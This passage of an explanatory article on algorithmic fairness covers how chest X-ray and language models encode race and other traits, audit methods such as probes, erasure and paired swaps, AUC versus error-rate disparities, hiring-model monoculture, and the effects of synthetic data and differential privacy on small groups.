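| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
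| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

Bone density, another possible explanation, differs on average between Black and white patients, but networks still recognised Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95 after the researchers removed bone density information from the images. The signal was spread across the image. When the researchers divided X-rays into nine squares, networks could usually predict race almost as well from a single square as from the whole image. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of machine could also predict race, and some information about race remained even when the researchers shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels.

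These controls show that no single factor on the list explains the result. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many small differences might together explain part of it. Later research has identified some of them. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that the way staff take the X-ray, such as from the front or the back, contributes a lot. Another study they cite predicted race using only the number of pixels at each level of brightness.

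The result does not extend to every kind of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart. They were much worse at predicting race, and worse still on videos from new hospitals. Their limited success with race seemed to come from predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

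Removing the signal for race from an X-ray is difficult because it is spread across the whole image. Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping images to the lungs before training a disease model. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the model fell only from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnosis was almost as accurate as before (0.738, down from 0.742). On images from the original hospital, cropping made no real difference to race prediction or diagnosis.

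### Encoding a group and using it

A neural network for X-rays turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its last layer combines those numbers into a score for a disease. To test whether the embedding encodes race, an auditor can leave it unchanged and train a new last layer, called a probe, to predict race from it.

A successful probe does not show that the disease model uses race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain that two tasks can draw on the same numbers but combine them differently. As a simplified example, suppose the embedding has only two numbers:

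disease score = x₁ + x₂

race score = x₁ − x₂

A patient with the values 3 and 1 and a patient with the values 1 and 3 both have a disease score of 4, so the disease model treats them identically. But their race scores are 2 and −2, so a probe can easily tell them apart.

Other tests are therefore necessary to find out whether a model uses what it encodes, and whether anyone is worse off.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a positive result shows |
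|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts the group from the embedding | The model encodes the group |
| Erasure | Removes the group information from the embedding and repeats the prediction | The prediction depended on that information |
| Paired swap | Changes one cue, such as a name, and nothing else | The cue affects the decision |
| Error rates by group | Compares decisions with the true outcomes | One group is worse off, whatever the cause |

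A paired swap works well for a résumé, but researchers can't simply replace the racial signal in an X-ray, so research on images has mostly relied on the other three tests.

### Do models that encode race make more unequal errors?

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that standard classifiers were more likely to label sick patients as healthy if those patients belonged to an under-served group, such as Black patients. This mistake can delay treatment. The finding came before anyone knew how well networks could recognise race.

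Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether the two findings were connected. They trained 3,456 models, using different settings and training methods, on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of X-rays from a Boston hospital. Among ordinary models, those that encoded a characteristic more strongly also tended to have larger gaps between groups in the rate of missed disease. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray shows any disease. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes using this kind of correlation as a routine test.

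A correlation across models is better evidence than a single probe, but something else could be affecting both quantities. Age, for instance, is related to many diseases, so a model that learns more about disease may also learn more about age.

Yang and colleagues reduced the gaps at the original hospital with training methods that discourage the use of group information, with little loss of overall accuracy. The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. Equalising error rates also made calibration less equal, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems.

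Part of a gap in error rates can come from differences in age and disease between the groups of patients in the test data. In the Boston data, 27% of X-rays from white patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of those from Black patients, who were also younger on average. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to make the groups comparable in age and disease, the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

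Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. On 666 X-rays, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, but it differed more between groups in how often it missed disease. On another 480 images, a probe of CheXzero identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists guessed race only slightly better than chance. This comparison cannot establish that CheXzero made unequal errors because it could recognise race.

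### What happens after erasing race

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the connection more directly in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They took embeddings from six large models, removed the part from which a weighted sum could predict a given patient characteristic, and trained new disease classifiers on the rest.

| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Loss of AUC for disease after removal |
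|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended far more on heart failure than on race, although race was easier to read from the embedding. Removing race left the racial gap in accuracy almost unchanged. The difference in AUC between the racial groups with the best and worst results went from 0.071 to 0.070. CheXzero showed a similar pattern, with a racial gap of 0.059, and removing race caused a loss of only 0.0013.

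A more flexible probe could still recover race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. The disease classifiers in this experiment could not use the remaining information about race because they were weighted sums themselves, but a more complicated classifier might.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari reported that erasure can narrow the gap between age groups. They removed age, sex and race together and measured how often a model labelled sick patients as healthy. With one set of embeddings, the gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With another, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first set, though this could have been chance, and barely changed with the second (10.6 to 9.6).

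The difference in metrics helps reconcile these results. Kim and colleagues measured AUC, which depends only on how well a model ranks the patients within each group. Askari and Golnari measured errors at a fixed cut-off, which also depends on whether one group's scores are higher overall.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In group B, every score is half a point higher for reasons unrelated to the disease. The hospital flags anyone who scores above 1.16.

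| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sick patients flagged | 80% | 91% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 12% | 25% |

Adding the same amount to every score in a group does not change the order of its patients, so the group's AUC stays the same. But healthy people in group B are twice as likely to get a false alarm.

This appears to be the usual pattern within a hospital. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from Boston and from Stanford. In neither hospital did any model have a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. In Boston, however, 107 of the models had a significant difference in false positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. At Stanford there were 54 such models,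 with a median of 6. ("Healthy" here means that the image did not show the condition in question.)

The models may not have ranked every group equally well, even though AUC didn't differ significantly, because the typical test in Boston could detect only differences larger than about 0.08. But the contrast between AUC and the false positive rates is large, and it remained in most models when the researchers compared patients of similar age with X-rays taken from the same side. It even appeared with an untrained network with random settings, which suggests that much of the shift comes from the images and patients rather than from what the network learned about race.

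An auditor who compares only AUCs could therefore miss nearly all of the disparity. Error rates can also be unreliable, because the disease labels mostly come from radiologists' reports and may contain the radiologists' biases.

The shift could also be corrected without retraining the model. In the example, raising the cut-off for group B by half a point would give both groups the error rates of group A. But the hospital would need to know each patient's group, and using a separate cut-off for each race raises legal and ethical problems. A hospital that has deleted race from its records can't make this correction or detect the difference in error rates.

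### Names, dialects, schools and clubs

People can more easily recognise the cues in a written application. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) mentions first names such as Jamal and activities such as softball, which can indicate an applicant's race or gender. A historically Black college or a women's engineering society is a more obvious cue. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text in which these names, places and groups of people occur together, so they can learn the connection without explicit instruction.

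Several weak cues can add up to a strong one. Suppose 12% of applicants belong to group B. A certain first name is 4 times as common in that group as among everyone else, a certain college 3 times and a certain club 5 times. If the cues are independent within each group, an applicant with all three has odds of

(0.12 / 0.88) × 4 × 3 × 5 ≈ 8.2

which is an 89% chance of belonging to group B. Real cues overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower. Still, an employer who removes only the name leaves odds of about 2 to 1.

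Dialect is harder to remove because it runs through the whole text. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the texts did not mention race.

The usual test for cues like these is a paired swap. An auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the name, and calculates

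effect of the name = P(interview | first name) − P(interview | second name)

This shows whether the model uses the name, which a probe cannot show. The effect does not always run in the expected direction. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details about the employer to hiring prompts, and the models they tested then favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' decisions also changed when an applicant's college was the only clue to race. The gaps nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the parts of the models' internal calculations that corresponded to race and gender. These models therefore clearly used the information they encoded, which was not clear for the X-ray models that encoded race.

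### How much weight a cue deserves

An employer can't judge ability from a first name, so any effect of swapping the name is suspicious. But many other cues, such as an applicant's neighbourhood or income band, are both informative and correlated with group membership. If changing one of these changes a model's decision, the auditor needs to know how much the decision should have changed.

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four language models to choose which of two simulated patients should get priority. In the main version, each patient had 12 numerical measurements. Eight always predicted medical risk. The other four were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. Wu and Xiao could make the proxies worthless for predicting risk or gradually make them more useful, so they knew how much weight the proxies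 should get.

The experiment measured a model's reliance on the proxies as follows:

1. Show the model 80 example patients with their risk scores.
2. Present a pair of new patients and record which one the model picks.
3. Replace one patient's four proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and ask again.
4. Average the change in the probability of being picked over 99 pairs, with each pair presented in both orders.

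For comparison, the researchers fitted a standard statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same 80 examples and tested it with the same swaps.

When the proxies had no bearing on patients' health, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The language models' reliance was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra, meaning that the proxies raised a patient's chance of getting priority by that much.

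The language models' reliance on the proxies hardly changed when the proxies became informative. The regression's reliance rose from zero to 23 points, while DeepSeek's went from 24 to 21. An ordinary paired swap would have shown about the same effect for DeepSeek both times, although its reliance was entirely unjustified the first time and close to correct the second. Across three of the models, reliance rose by an average of only 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the regression's. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figure was 0.28 in a repeated test, still far below 1.

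Part of the problem was how the numbers were presented. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four categories and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies were again useless.

| Model | Reliance with levels | Reliance with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
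| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, though the difference for DeepSeek could be chance. Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores are ordered in a similar way and tend to vary between groups. A lender could run the same check on its own model by replacing its credit tier names with codes.

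With real hospital records, the average effect was tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose which of two discharged patients to phone first. In each pair, Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's insurance type and admission route with values drawn from the other racial group's pattern, and left the other patient unchanged. This changed the first patient's probability of being chosen by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. But the model overreacted to one particular change. When Wu and Xiao switched a patient from a private insurer to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and made Medicaid a real predictor of risk, the correct change was 10 points and the model's was 40.

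The experiment did not involve job applicants or borrowers, and its simulated patients were described in lists of numbers rather than prose. The size of the effects also varied with the names of the measurements and the number of examples. Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in many audits of language models, which report that a decision changed but not whether the evidence justified the change. Checking accuracy would not have been enough either, since in one comparison, models whose accuracy differed by about 2 points differed in reliance by nearly 17.

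### Hiring from computer games

Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring system that used no text. The company pymetrics had applicants play up to 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish how current employees played from how other people played. The model then recommended some applicants to the employer, and employers usually rejected the rest.

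The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold used in US employment law. But the legal test applies to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, about 82, or 10.6%, had a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant difference. These popular positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

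An overall ratio can hide such cases because positions that favour a group offset those that disadvantage it. Suppose an employer has two jobs, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It selects 60 from A and 40 from B for the first job, and 40 from A and 60 from B for the second. The overall ratio is 1, but the ratio for the first job is 0.67.

This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model before using it. The data cannot show whether the models encoded race, or why the groups' results differed. Nobody can calculate equal opportunity either, because the data don't include how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race.

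Employers' use of the same supplier creates a further problem, called algorithmic monoculture. A cue that wrongly counts against someone at one employer can count against them at many others. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

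### Why synthetic data copy the disparity

A faithful synthetic copy of the two-district lender's records would lead to the same refusals as the real ones. The formula for the gap in approvals shows why. For a model that decides by an input x, such as a district, the gap between two groups is

gap = sum over all values of x of [P(x | A) − P(x | B)] × approval rate at x

The approval rates depend on the default rate for each value of x, which a faithful synthetic data generator reproduces. The generator also cannot change the other terms, because they depend on where real applicants live. The synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team released likewise kept the racial disparity of the originals.

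Breaking the link between group and district in the synthetic records does not help. Suppose the generator scatters both groups evenly over the two districts but keeps the default rates of 10% and 20%. An audit of the synthetic data would find no gap between the groups, but the lender's model would be unchanged and would still refuse most of group B once real people applied. To change the decisions, the generator has to change the default rates, which makes sense only if there is reason to think the recorded rates are wrong.

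Synthetic data do not guarantee privacy either. Askari and Golnari cite research in which medical image generators memorised some of their training images, with rare and distinctive ones at greater risk.

### Why privacy noise falls hardest on small groups

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes:

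P(result | data with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data without the person)

The same limit applies with the two sides reversed. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, one person can make any result at most about 11% more likely. For a count, a standard way to achieve this is to add random noise with a typical size of about 1.4 / ε, or 14 people here. The typical size of the noise is the same whether the count is large or small.

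Suppose a lender uses published default counts for two districts that both have a true default rate of 10%. The lender refuses everyone from a district whose rate appears to be above 15%.

| | Large district | Small district |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 8,000 | 80 |
| Defaults | 800 | 8 |
| Typical error in the published rate | 0.2 points | 18 points |
| Chance that the lender refuses everyone | practically zero | 34% |

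The noise is equally likely to make the small district's default rate look too high or too low. But its residents already deserved approval, so the only error that can affect them is a wrongful denial. If one group lives mainly in small districts, its members receive most of these denials.

Training a neural network privately has a similar effect. The usual method limits how much each example can change the network and then adds noise. Examples from a small group are often unusual, so the limit removes more of what the network would have learned from them. There are also too few of these examples to outweigh the noise. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained networks to classify faces by gender. The networks were less accurate for people with darker skin, and private training widened the gap.

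Askari and Golnari cite a 2024 study of medical images as evidence that private training can preserve fairness as well as erode it. In the table, the noise appears to matter less when groups are larger or the privacy guarantee is weaker.

Their own experiment suggests that using a simpler classifier or training for less time can also reduce exposure, without adding noise. They tested how well an attacker could tell whether a patient's X-rays had been in a model's training data. With one set of embeddings, the attacker's AUC was 0.91 against a flexible classifier after long training, but 0.69 against a simple one that diagnosed patients just as accurately. Shorter training helped about as much. Neither change provides a guarantee like that of differential privacy, and 0.69 is still well above chance.

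Erasing age, sex and race from the embeddings did not hinder the attack, although it had reduced the age gap in missed disease. Patients were not easier to identify when the model encoded their demographics more strongly. The patients who were easier to identify tended to have unusual combinations of findings, whatever their demographic group.
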